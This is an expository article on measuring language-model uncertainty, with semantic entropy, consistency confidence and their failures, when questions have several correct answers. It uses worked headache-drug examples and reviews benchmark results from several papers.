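# Measuring uncertainty when a language model's correct answer is a set of labels

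## What sampling-based uncertainty measures, and three kinds of question with several right answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may give different answers to the same question. Uncertainty quantification tries to attach a number to an answer so that a user has some idea how far to trust it. One large family of methods does this by asking the model the same question many times, measuring how much the answers differ, and treating wide disagreement as a warning.

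*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied these methods on questions with one right answer. Many practical questions have several. A headache has several suitable drugs, and a patient's record may call for several diagnosis codes. Each drug or code is a label. A set-valued answer consists of zero, one or several labels, and it is correct as a whole only if it contains all the right labels and no wrong ones. Disagreement between samples is harder to interpret on these questions, because the model may be guessing or may have several right labels to choose from.

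### From repeated samples to a score

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sample answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1. Temperature controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most probable ones. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer, and used it to judge the model's accuracy. Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported in 2024 that their results were not very sensitive to the details of sampling.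 The temperature should stay fixed, because scores from different temperatures are not comparable.

Answers must be grouped by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings that mean the same thing. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if, given the question, each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Errors in this step can make a consistent model look uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues describe this happening with a question about the launch of a television service, where the classifier separated "1998" from "1 October 1998".

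Now suppose that M samples fall into groups, with nᵢ samples in group i, and write pᵢ = nᵢ / M for the share of each group. Semantic entropy, in its count-based form, is

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

measured in bits. Consistency confidence is simpler. It is the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer a user wants to score:

C = (number of samples that agree with the answer) / M

Take the question "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol?", whose one right answer is acetaminophen, known in many countries as paracetamol. Imagine ten samples: "acetaminophen" four times, "it's acetaminophen" twice, "paracetamol" twice, "ibuprofen" once and "aspirin" once. Grouping by meaning leaves three groups with shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

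H = 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.92 bits

and the consistency confidence of "acetaminophen" is 0.8. Without the grouping there would be five distinct strings and an entropy of 2.12 bits, most of it due to wording. For scale, ten samples that all agree give 0 bits and ten that all differ give 3.32.

Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, while consistency confidence is calculated for one answer. If the system had returned "ibuprofen", its confidence would be 0.1, but the entropy would still be 0.92 bits. Consistency confidence also does not depend on how the samples that differ from the answer are distributed. If both of the samples that differed from "acetaminophen" had been "ibuprofen", the entropy would drop to 0.72 bits, but the confidence of "acetaminophen" would stay at 0.8.

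If a model exposes its token probabilities, one can use them instead of counts. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers in it, rescaled so that the groups add up to one. The formula in the 2024 paper is the better one to implement, because the estimator printed in the 2023 paper averages the log-probabilities of the groups with equal weight. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, that estimator gives 1.74 bits, while the definition of entropy gives 0.47. Farquhar and colleagues found that the count-based version, which needs only the model's text, performs about as well as the one with probabilities.

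### What the scores are for

Users of these scores want to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, or have the system abstain, meaning it withholds an answer when the uncertainty is too high. They could also send flagged questions to a search tool or a person.

Such a score is usually tested with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. For example, suppose a model gives three correct answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones with 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all doesn't change it. Semantic entropy has to be reversed for this test, so that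 low entropy counts as high confidence.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. This makes it a useful signal, but far from a guarantee. The method catches what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception absorbed from its training data. *Position*, a conference paper whose subtitle calls uncertainty quantification for language models "just unsupervised clustering", goes further, arguing that most current methods measure internal consistency and cannot detect whether an answer is true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses repeated errors. How many it misses is still disputed, and their results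 cannot settle this for current systems, because they tested models such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B on questions without their source passages, which were removed to provoke confabulation.

### Ignorance and real multiplicity

Samples can disagree because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the true distribution of answers, and it would remain even if the model's knowledge were complete.

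*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) illustrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the example of asking a model to name a way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. A well-informed model may answer with the distance ladder (which uses certain stars and supernovae as standard candles) in one sample and with time delays in gravitationally lensed light in the next. Both answers are right, and the spread between them is aleatoric. If the model answers in another sample with tracking the colour of moonlight reflected off distant asteroids, which is nonsense, the spread is epistemic.

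The literature uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. Park and Cho split total uncertainty into two terms. Their aleatoric term is the entropy of the model's own distribution over meanings. Their epistemic term is the average divergence between that distribution and those of other models that the same training data could have produced. Under these definitions, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. But Farquhar and colleagues, who do not separate the two kinds, use semantic entropy to detect errors caused by a lack of knowledge.

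For example, a model asked for the active ingredient of a painkiller brand it has never come across might spread its answers over ten substances. Other models trained on the same data might well spread theirs in the same way. The divergence term is then close to zero and the formula classifies the whole spread as aleatoric, although the question has one right answer and the spread comes entirely from ignorance. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem, though it uses several different models rather than several versions of one. It treats high spread within each model, combined with agreement between the models, as a sign that multiple reasonable answers exist, but this pattern could equally be a sign of ignorance that the models share.

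The definitions given first avoid this problem because they refer to the true distribution of answers, not the model's. They also explain why semantic entropy works as well as it does on single-answer questions. The true distribution for such a question puts all its weight on one meaning, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and any spread that remains after grouping answers by meaning must come from epistemic uncertainty or the randomness of sampling. This inference fails when several labels are correct.

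### One subject, three questions

How sampling-based uncertainty fails depends on what the question asks for. To keep the numbers small, we can assume that exactly four over-the-counter drugs are right for a headache: acetaminophen, aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen.

"Name one over-the-counter drug for a headache" is a name-one question. It asks for a single label, and any of the four is correct. If a model answers acetaminophen in half of its samples and ibuprofen in the other half, that split is not a sign that it is unsure whether its answer is right. A model is uncertain in the sense users care about when it puts substantial probability on labels outside the four. Entropy over single answers is misleading because it doesn't distinguish probability spread among the four labels from probability on labels outside them.

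Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 name-one questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. The questions follow templates such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two given years. Widening the range of years raises the number of right answers without changing the rest of the wording. The team chose "Name one" over "List" or "What are some" so that each response would contain a single item.

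"List all the over-the-counter drugs for a headache" is a list-all question, and its correct answer is the full set of four. The wording of a question determines which kind it is. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) changed "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?" to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Both versions rely on the same facts, but a model that can recall only one faction fails the first and passes the second. Their source was *MAQA* (2024), a dataset of questions with several right answers, usually phrased to ask for all of them.

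Having several right labels has a different effect in a list-all question, because together they form one right answer. A fully informed model would return the same set every time, apart from wording and order. Suppose six of ten sampled lists contain all four drugs and the other four omit only naproxen. This variation does indicate a gap, either in the model's information about naproxen or in how thoroughly it lists items, since a model may stop a list early without being uncertain about the missing item. The gap concerns only naproxen, since the other three drugs appear in all ten lists.

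In the third kind of question, the right answers have different probabilities. An example is "What do people usually take for a headache?" Suppose that 50% of people take ibuprofen, 35% acetaminophen, 10% aspirin and 5% naproxen (invented figures). Ibuprofen is the best single reply, but fully knowing the answer means knowing the shares. If a model's samples matched the shares exactly, the entropy would be 1.58 bits even though the model knew the shares. If it answered "ibuprofen" ten times out of ten, the entropy would be 0 bits, but its answers would badly misrepresent what people take. For this question, being uncertain means not knowing the shares or having them wrong, and no entropy value, high or low, is enough on its own to detect that.

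Studying this kind of question requires knowing the true probabilities. *Entropy Is Not Enough* introduces two question-answering datasets that provide them. Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, study scenarios where theory fixes the outcome probabilities, so the model's token probabilities should match them.

| Question | Correct answer | Spread that a fully informed model could still show | What "uncertain" should mean |
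|---|---|---|---|
| Name-one | Any one right label | Any split among the right labels | Probability on labels outside the right set |
| List-all | The full set of right labels | Wording and order only | Doubt about which labels belong in the set |
| Right answers with different probabilities | The distribution over labels | The true distribution itself | Distance between the model's shares and the true ones |

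Ambiguity differs from multiplicity, although papers often treat them together. "What should I take for it?" has no settled answer until someone explains what "it" is. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, count ambiguity as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which is reasonable in theory, but in practice the remedies differ. Goloburda and colleagues argue that a gap in knowledge calls for abstaining or looking the answer up, that real variety among right answers may call for presenting several of them, and that an ambiguous question calls for asking the user what they meant. The three models they tested rarely asked, and mostly picked one reading and answered it. Ambiguity and multiplicity also affect the scores differently. In *MAQA*, the move from single-answer to multi-answer questions lowered AUROC much more on the MAQA dataset than on AmbigQA, a collection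 of ambiguous questions. The paper's explanation is that most AmbigQA questions, ambiguous or not, still ask for one answer.

### A set of answers or a set of candidates

A set-valued answer is easy to confuse with a prediction set, which looks identical but lists candidates for one unknown true label. If a patient took a single tablet and cannot remember which, the prediction set {ibuprofen, naproxen} means "one of these two". As the answer to a list-all question, the same set means "both of these, and nothing else".

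A prediction set grows as uncertainty grows, so one with ten candidates usually means the model has little idea which is right. But if a question has ten right labels, the model may still be certain of a set-valued answer that lists all ten. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for building prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate, can be applied to set-valued answers too, but each candidate is then a whole set, such as all four drugs or all of them except naproxen.

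For list-all questions, one can score the samples label by label or treat each set as a single answer. In the ten sampled lists above, the inclusion frequency (the share of sampled sets that contain a given label) is 1 for acetaminophen, aspirin and ibuprofen, and 0.6 for naproxen. When each set is scored as a single answer, the full list has a consistency confidence of 0.6, and the entropy over the two distinct lists is 0.97 bits. Scoring by label shows which labels are in doubt and would let a system release three drugs while holding back the fourth. Scoring the whole set addresses whether the list is right as it stands, but in this plain form it treats a list that lacks one drug as no closer to the full list than one with four wrong drugs. The choice depends largely on whether a partly right answer is useful to the person who asked.

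## Why entropy over single answers misleads when several answers are right

Wang and colleagues give two questions about painkillers. A model correctly answers "What is the active ingredient in Tylenol for headaches?" with acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples. It also answers "What is an over-the-counter drug I can take for a headache?" correctly in 18 of 20 samples, but six of those answers are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen. The model is equally accurate on both questions, yet its consistency confidence in acetaminophen is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

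If the system had returned ibuprofen for the headache, the confidence would have been 0.6, which is still too low for a model that is right 90% of the time. Semantic entropy has the same problem. If the two wrong samples differ from each other, it is 0.57 bits for the Tylenol question and 1.40 bits for the headache question.

A weaker model might answer the Tylenol question with ibuprofen twelve times, acetaminophen six times and two other drugs once each. These shares are the same as in the headache example, so the entropy is again 1.40 bits and the confidence in acetaminophen is again 0.3. But here only 30% of the samples are right. Any score that depends only on the shares gives both models the same value.

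*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticizes semantic entropy for the same reason and adds that different right answers can be compatible with each other. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the reverse does not hold, so semantic entropy puts the two answers in separate groups. This raises the entropy even though both answers may be right about the same event.

### How large the effect is

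Wang and colleagues built MACE to measure this effect. The benchmark needed complete lists of right answers, because a right answer missing from the list would count as an error. Most of the facts came from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and covered award winners, office holders, regions of countries, rivers and languages. A sixth group of questions, about numbers such as primes, came from fixed rules. Automatic filters for obscure or faulty entries removed 92.4% of the data, and ten experts then removed 19% of the remaining subjects. To reduce the risk of gaps in the lists, the team kept only awards with a single winner each year and an unbroken record.

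A single river or language doesn't always have enough right answers, so the team combined several in one question, such as one asking the model to "Name one country through which" any of three given rivers flows. Each of the six domains has 500 questions for each number of right answers.

The experiments covered 15 methods and nine models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families, all released in 2024. For sampling-based methods, Wang and colleagues drew 20 answers per question at temperature 1. They measured accuracy on a separate answer at temperature 0, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-3.1-70B gave these results, in percent:

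| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency confidence | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |

The last row converts entropy H into a confidence with the formula e^(−H), so that zero entropy becomes 100%. On questions with one right answer, consistency confidence is about three points above accuracy. With six right answers, it is almost 26 points below. When a question has more right answers, the model is more likely to give one of them, but its samples can also spread over more answers, which raises entropy and lowers the confidence.

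Methods that look at only one generated answer also have this problem. Perplexity, which derives confidence from the token probabilities of a single answer, falls from 77.6 to 71.0 because the model has to choose between right answers as soon as it starts writing. Wang and colleagues give the example of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. A model that has learned both names must divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick". Across the benchmark, the average entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for those with six.

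A fall in average confidence matters more when questions have different numbers of right answers, because ranking them together by confidence can put wrong answers above right ones. For example, a right answer to a question with six right answers may have a confidence of 0.3, while a wrong answer to a question with only one has 0.5, and this misordered pair lowers AUROC. If every question had the same number of right answers, users could lower their confidence threshold to compensate.

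For Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC of consistency confidence fell from 0.802 on single-answer questions to 0.753 on a mixture of all four question types, and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.789 to 0.725. Wang and colleagues say that existing methods collapse on mixed questions, which seems too strong for these two. Their own method, which adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers, reached 0.767 on the same mixture.

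### Why larger models can lose more confidence

Llama-3.1-70B's consistency confidence fell by 0.154 from questions with one right answer to questions with six, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by only 0.056. Part of the difference is due to the larger model's higher starting confidence (0.513 against 0.360), but its fall was also proportionally larger (30% against 16%).

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call knowledge coverage. If a question has six right answers, a model that has learned only one of them will keep repeating it, and its confidence will stay high. A model that has learned all six may divide its samples among them, and if it does so evenly, no answer gets a confidence above about 0.17. The second model then looks less certain, although it has learned more of the right answers.

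To measure coverage, the team grouped the 20 samples by meaning, added up the generation probabilities of the answers in each group, and counted the groups whose total was at least 0.1. Larger models had more such groups, and the gap widened as the number of right answers grew. Consistency confidence in the Qwen2.5 family fits this pattern well, falling more in larger models. From one right answer to six, it fell by 0.012 for the 7B model, 0.017 for the 14B, 0.037 for the 32B and 0.056 for the 72B. It fell by 0.175 for GPT-4o and 0.036 for GPT-4o-mini. Size cannot fully explain the drops, though, since confidence fell no more for Qwen2.5-72B than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

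The direct test of the explanation is less convincing. If wide coverage lowers confidence, the two should be negatively correlated. They are for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, at −0.68 or stronger for every number of right answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, the correlation shrinks from −0.393 with one right answer to −0.055 with six, where a negative correlation matters most to the explanation. The correlation is positive throughout for Llama-3.1-8B and practically zero for Qwen2.5-7B.

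Another problem is that the knowledge coverage measure counts groups of answers without checking whether the answers are right, so a model whose samples vary among several wrong answers can also have wide coverage. Coverage and consistency both depend on how the same kind of samples spread out, so some negative correlation would be likely whatever the cause. Knowledge coverage is a plausible explanation for the sharper drop in larger models, but these correlations do not establish it.

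### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why entropy works when a question has one right answer but becomes unreliable when it has several. They contrast "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", whose only answer is insulin, with a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers to the second question, but they are not equally likely.

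Let p∗ be the true distribution over answers, after grouping by meaning, and let p be the model's distribution. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two:

CE(p∗, p) = − Σ p∗(y) log p(y)

where the sum runs over all answers y. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who expects answers to follow p when they really follow p∗. It splits exactly into two terms:

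CE(p∗, p) = H(p∗) + KL(p∗‖p)

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p∗), is the aleatoric uncertainty and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p∗‖p) = Σ p∗(y) log [p∗(y) / p(y)], is the epistemic uncertainty. It is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one, and positive otherwise.

We can apply this to the earlier question of what people usually take for a headache, where H(p∗) is 1.58 bits. The table compares three models, and the first model's probabilities match the true shares. Each row gives the probabilities of ibuprofen, acetaminophen, aspirin and naproxen, in that order.

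| Model's shares | Entropy of the model's answers | Epistemic uncertainty, KL(p∗‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 10%, 5% | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 5%, 10%, 35%, 50% | 1.58 bits | 1.95 bits |

The model with the right shares and the model with those shares in reverse order have the same entropy, although the reversed model is badly wrong about what people take. The model with equal shares has the highest entropy but is much closer to the truth than the reversed model. Sampling reveals only the middle column, but the user needs the last column.

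### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

If only one answer y∗ is right, H(p∗) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to −log p(y∗), which depends only on the probability the model gives that answer.

When only one answer is right, high entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. A distribution with high entropy cannot put much probability on any single answer, including the right one. If α is the largest probability any answer can have at a given level of entropy, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log α. With four possible answers, for instance, an entropy of 1.36 bits means no answer has a probability above 0.7, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.51 bits. At the maximum entropy of 2 bits, every answer has a probability of 0.25 and the epistemic uncertainty is exactly 2 bits.

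Low entropy does not come with such a firm guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. But if the model is good on average, this cannot happen often. Suppose the entropy is at most 0.469 bits, so that the model's favourite answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.15 bits. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of 0.1 or less, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least 3.32 bits. A few such mistakes would push up the model's average loss (the average of −log p(y∗) over all questions), so a low average loss limits their number. In symbols,

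Pr(favourite answer is right | low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / [−log(1 − γ) × Pr(low entropy)]

where L is the average loss and γ is the minimum probability of the favourite answer, here 0.9. If 80% of questions have low entropy and the average loss is 0.5 bits, the favourite answer is right in at least 81% of the low-entropy cases. With an average loss of 2 bits, the guarantee drops to 25%. It also holds only across questions as a whole, not for any particular one.

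These two bounds together force entropy and epistemic uncertainty to move roughly in step on single-answer questions.

### Why the model's answers are not enough when there are several

Both bounds rely on p∗ giving all its weight to one answer. Tomov and colleagues show that without this restriction, no function of the model's answer distribution can identify epistemic uncertainty.

Whatever distribution p a model assigns to K answers, the true distribution p∗ might be identical to p, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Or p∗ might put all its weight on the answer with the lowest probability under p. If that probability is p_min, the epistemic uncertainty is −log p_min, which is at least log K because the smallest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. Any score that depends only on p is the same in both cases.

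In the headache example at the start of this section, the four answers had shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if these are the true shares, and 4.32 bits if the only right answer is one of those that came up once in 20 samples. The result applies to semantic entropy, consistency confidence and any other formula computed from the same shares. Drawing more samples does not help, because it improves the estimate of p but gives no information about p∗.

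This is a worst-case argument. With a reasonably good model, the least likely answer would rarely be the only right one. The proof does not establish how often a score will mislead on ordinary questions, and it does not apply to methods that use something other than p, such as the wording of the question or the model's internal state.

Entropy is hard to interpret here because, as Tomov and colleagues explain, a user rarely knows in advance how much spread to expect in the true answers, and so cannot know whether high or low entropy is the warning sign. Having several right answers would not cause this difficulty by itself. If we knew that four drugs were right and equally likely, p∗ would be uniform and we could calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly. It would be zero for a model that split its answers evenly among the four, and 2.99 bits for a model that gave one drug a probability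 of 97% and the others 1% each. Low entropy would then be the warning sign, the opposite of the rule for single-answer questions.

### Why ensembles share the problem

Using several models seems a natural way out, since models that lack knowledge might disagree with one another. The standard score for such an ensemble is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model:

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

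Here pᵢ is one model's distribution and p̄ is the average of all the models' distributions. The score is high when each model puts most of its probability on one answer but that answer differs between models.

Mutual information can never exceed H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged answers. When there is one right answer, high mutual information therefore implies high epistemic uncertainty, because high entropy does. When there may be several, mutual information can mislead in the same way as entropy. Suppose four models each always recommend a different one of the four headache drugs. Each model has an entropy of zero and their average has an entropy of 2 bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits, the highest possible value. But if the four drugs really are equally likely, the averaged distribution is exactly right and its epistemic uncertainty is zero.

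### Testing the theory on questions with known shares

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known p∗. They took questions from *MAQA* and AmbigQA, used a language model to reword them so that each asked for a single answer, and estimated p∗ from English Wikipedia. The resulting datasets, MAQA∗ and AmbigQA∗, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

The estimate is based on how often each fact appears in text. For every question, the team extracted a keyword and searched Wikipedia for passages that contained both the keyword and a given answer. A language model then checked whether each passage stated the fact, because a passage that mentions Steve Jobs and Apple may say that he ran the company, not that he founded it. Each answer's share of the passages became its probability. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the search found 188 passages for Elsa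 and 91 for Anna, so p∗ is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The team discarded a question if any of its right answers had no passages.

Tomov and colleagues argue that p∗ should reflect a model's training data, since an ideal model would converge on the distribution in that data. But the developers of these models do not publish their training data, so the paper uses Wikipedia, which most of them train on, as a stand-in.

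The team then drew 30 answers per question from six models, at each model's default settings, and calculated the true epistemic uncertainty, KL(p∗‖p). They evaluated each score by its concordance, which is how often the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Concordance works like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance. For comparison, the team used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions they treated as having one right answer each.

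| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe, Gemma 3-12B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe, Gemma 3-12B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Across all six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA∗, and between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA∗. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, did hardly better. *Entropy Is Not Enough* also reports results close to random, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

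"Close to random" describes the results on MAQA∗ well, but those on AmbigQA∗ less well. This is probably because MAQA∗ has more aleatoric uncertainty, averaging about 1.6 bits compared with 0.9 bits on AmbigQA∗, where many questions have one dominant answer. Tomov and colleagues sorted questions by H(p∗) and found that the scores performed worse as it rose. For the questions with the most aleatoric uncertainty, several scores even ran in the wrong direction, as the example with four equally likely drugs suggests they would.

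The probes are small models that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from a language model's internal activations, just before it starts to answer. The impossibility proof does not cover them, because activations may contain more information than the answer distribution. The team concludes that the activations don't help, but the evidence is weaker here. On MAQA∗ the probes did slightly better than semantic entropy for all the base models. Also, with 468 questions and three-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on only about 312 examples.

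Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. As Gemma 3 grew from 1B to 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.85, 0.91 and 0.93. On MAQA∗ it fell from 0.69 to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52. A small model often knows none of the right answers and produces an arbitrary mixture, so its high entropy does indicate ignorance. A larger model is more likely to know several, so its entropy is a weaker sign of ignorance. This agrees with the larger drops in confidence that Wang and colleagues found within model families, and it suggests that better models will not solve the problem. On AmbigQA∗, however, size made almost no difference.

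Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, had a different problem. For most questions their entropy fell to zero, even when several answers were right, and their distributions were further from p∗ than the base models' were. When a model gives the same answer every time, a sampling-based score has no variation to measure. This also lowered the results on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy's result for Gemma 3-12B dropped from 0.91 with the base model to 0.76 with the instruction-tuned one.

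### How far to trust the estimated shares

These results depend on how accurate the estimates of p∗ are. Tomov and colleagues checked the estimates by repeating the Wikipedia counts on two larger collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was between 0.05 and 0.10 for each pair of sources. For Gemma 3-12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA∗ was 0.55 with the counts from either Wikipedia or RedPajama, and 0.53 with those from the Pile.

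Many counts are small, so the team also tested the effect of uncertainty in p∗ by replacing each fixed p∗ with a range of plausible distributions around it (a Dirichlet distribution). Semantic entropy did worse as they allowed more uncertainty, and its score fell to 0.50 on MAQA∗ and 0.56 on AmbigQA∗. Noise in the counts is therefore probably not masking a strong relationship, at least if the noise has the form this test assumes.

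All of these checks assume that the frequency of a fact in text is the right standard for how often a model should give it as an answer. In support, the team found that models came closer to p∗ on facts with higher counts. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach p∗ even with unlimited data. The standard is also debatable for questions that ask for just one answer. A model that answers "Elsa" every time is always right, yet the team's method, which gives answers that never appear in the samples a probability of 0.01, assigns it an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.3 bits.

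The single-answer baseline, TriviaQA, also has some aleatoric uncertainty because some of its questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, put the share at about 16%. This probably changes little, because the contrast between the datasets is so large.

### Using correctness as the standard

A user who asks for one headache drug mostly cares whether the answer is right, not whether the model's samples match a frequency table. When judged by correctness, the scores degrade less. For example, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.725 on the mixed MACE questions. Goloburda and colleagues provide another example, from an experiment that needed no estimate of p∗.

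Researchers wrote 539 sets of three questions on the same subject: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several right answers, and an ambiguous one. They tested 16 methods on five models and measured how well each method's uncertainty score picks out the answers to reject. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, is based on the quality of the answers that remain as the most uncertain are rejected first. It is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. All 16 methods did worse when several answers were right, though no method's ratio fell to zero. The ratio fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy and from 0.511 to 0.386 for consistency.

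One likely reason is that a model that doesn't know the answer often spreads its samples over more answers than a model that knows several right ones. Ten samples that name ten different wrong drugs have an entropy of 3.32 bits, while ten split evenly between two right drugs have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy distinguishes these cases, but it cannot distinguish an even split between two right drugs from an even split between two wrong ones.

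The wording of the question matters too. In *MAQA*, models had to produce all the right answers at once, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite it as evidence that entropy and consistency remain robust when several answers are right. The near-random results on MAQA∗ seem to contradict this, but Tomov and colleagues explicitly exclude the task of giving all the answers at once from their analysis. The two findings concern different kinds of question and different standards of error, so both can be true.

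Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested whether knowing that a question is ambiguous makes the scores more useful. On questions with little ambiguity, errors became more common as semantic entropy rose, but on highly ambiguous questions the error rate was about the same at low and high entropy. They then trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and chose between them using either the true ambiguity label or a predicted one. This and a related method improved the prediction–rejection ratio of individual scores by more than 10 points on standard datasets.

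Semantic entropy barely distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, its AUROC was only 0.54, whereas classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. The experiments mostly concern questions with more than one reading, so the gains may not carry over to clear questions with several right answers.

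## Turning sampled text into sets of labels

Computing entropy or consistency confidence only requires deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. For set-valued answers, software must also extract the labels from each reply before scoring it. The extracted labels depend on the wording of the request for labels and on how the software parses the reply.

### Ways to ask for labels

One can find out which headache drugs a model treats as correct by asking it many times to name one drug, asking it many times to list all of them, or asking about each drug separately ("Is naproxen an over-the-counter drug for a headache?").

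Name-one questions take little compute because the replies are short, but they show only which labels the model gives most often. Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often give the same answer every time, and a model that always answers "ibuprofen" may be able to name the other three drugs or none of them. Replies to a list-all question are longer, but each one also shows which labels the model puts together. Yes-or-no questions test each label separately, so a high probability for aspirin doesn't lower the probability for naproxen. However, someone must supply the candidate labels, and the separate answers don't show which labels go together.

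*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) also compares labels in pairs. The model chooses which of two labels fits a text better, with "none" included as an extra label. A label that ranks above "none" probably applies. The table gives the number of calls for K candidate labels and M samples.

| Way of asking | Calls | Calls if K = 15 and M = 12 | What the replies reveal |
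|---|---|---|---|
| Name one | M | 12 | How often the model picks each label |
| List all | M | 12 | Inclusion frequencies, and which labels appear together |
| Yes or no for each label | K with token probabilities, K × M without | 15 or 180 | A separate probability for each label |
| Compare labels in pairs | K(K + 1)/2 with token probabilities | 120 | A ranking of the labels, with "none" as the cut-off |

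Yes-or-no and pairwise questions need only one call each if the model exposes its token probabilities. Ma and colleagues also tried estimating these probabilities by sampling, but found that this only added noise.

### What single choices leave out

Name-one replies are easy to collect, but even many of them may not be enough to reconstruct the full set. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails in a related setting, where language models rate the output of other systems. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, so a rater asked whether it is toxic could reasonably accept both "yes" and "no". The paper calls this rating indeterminacy. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one rating, whereas a response set contains every rating that could reasonably apply.

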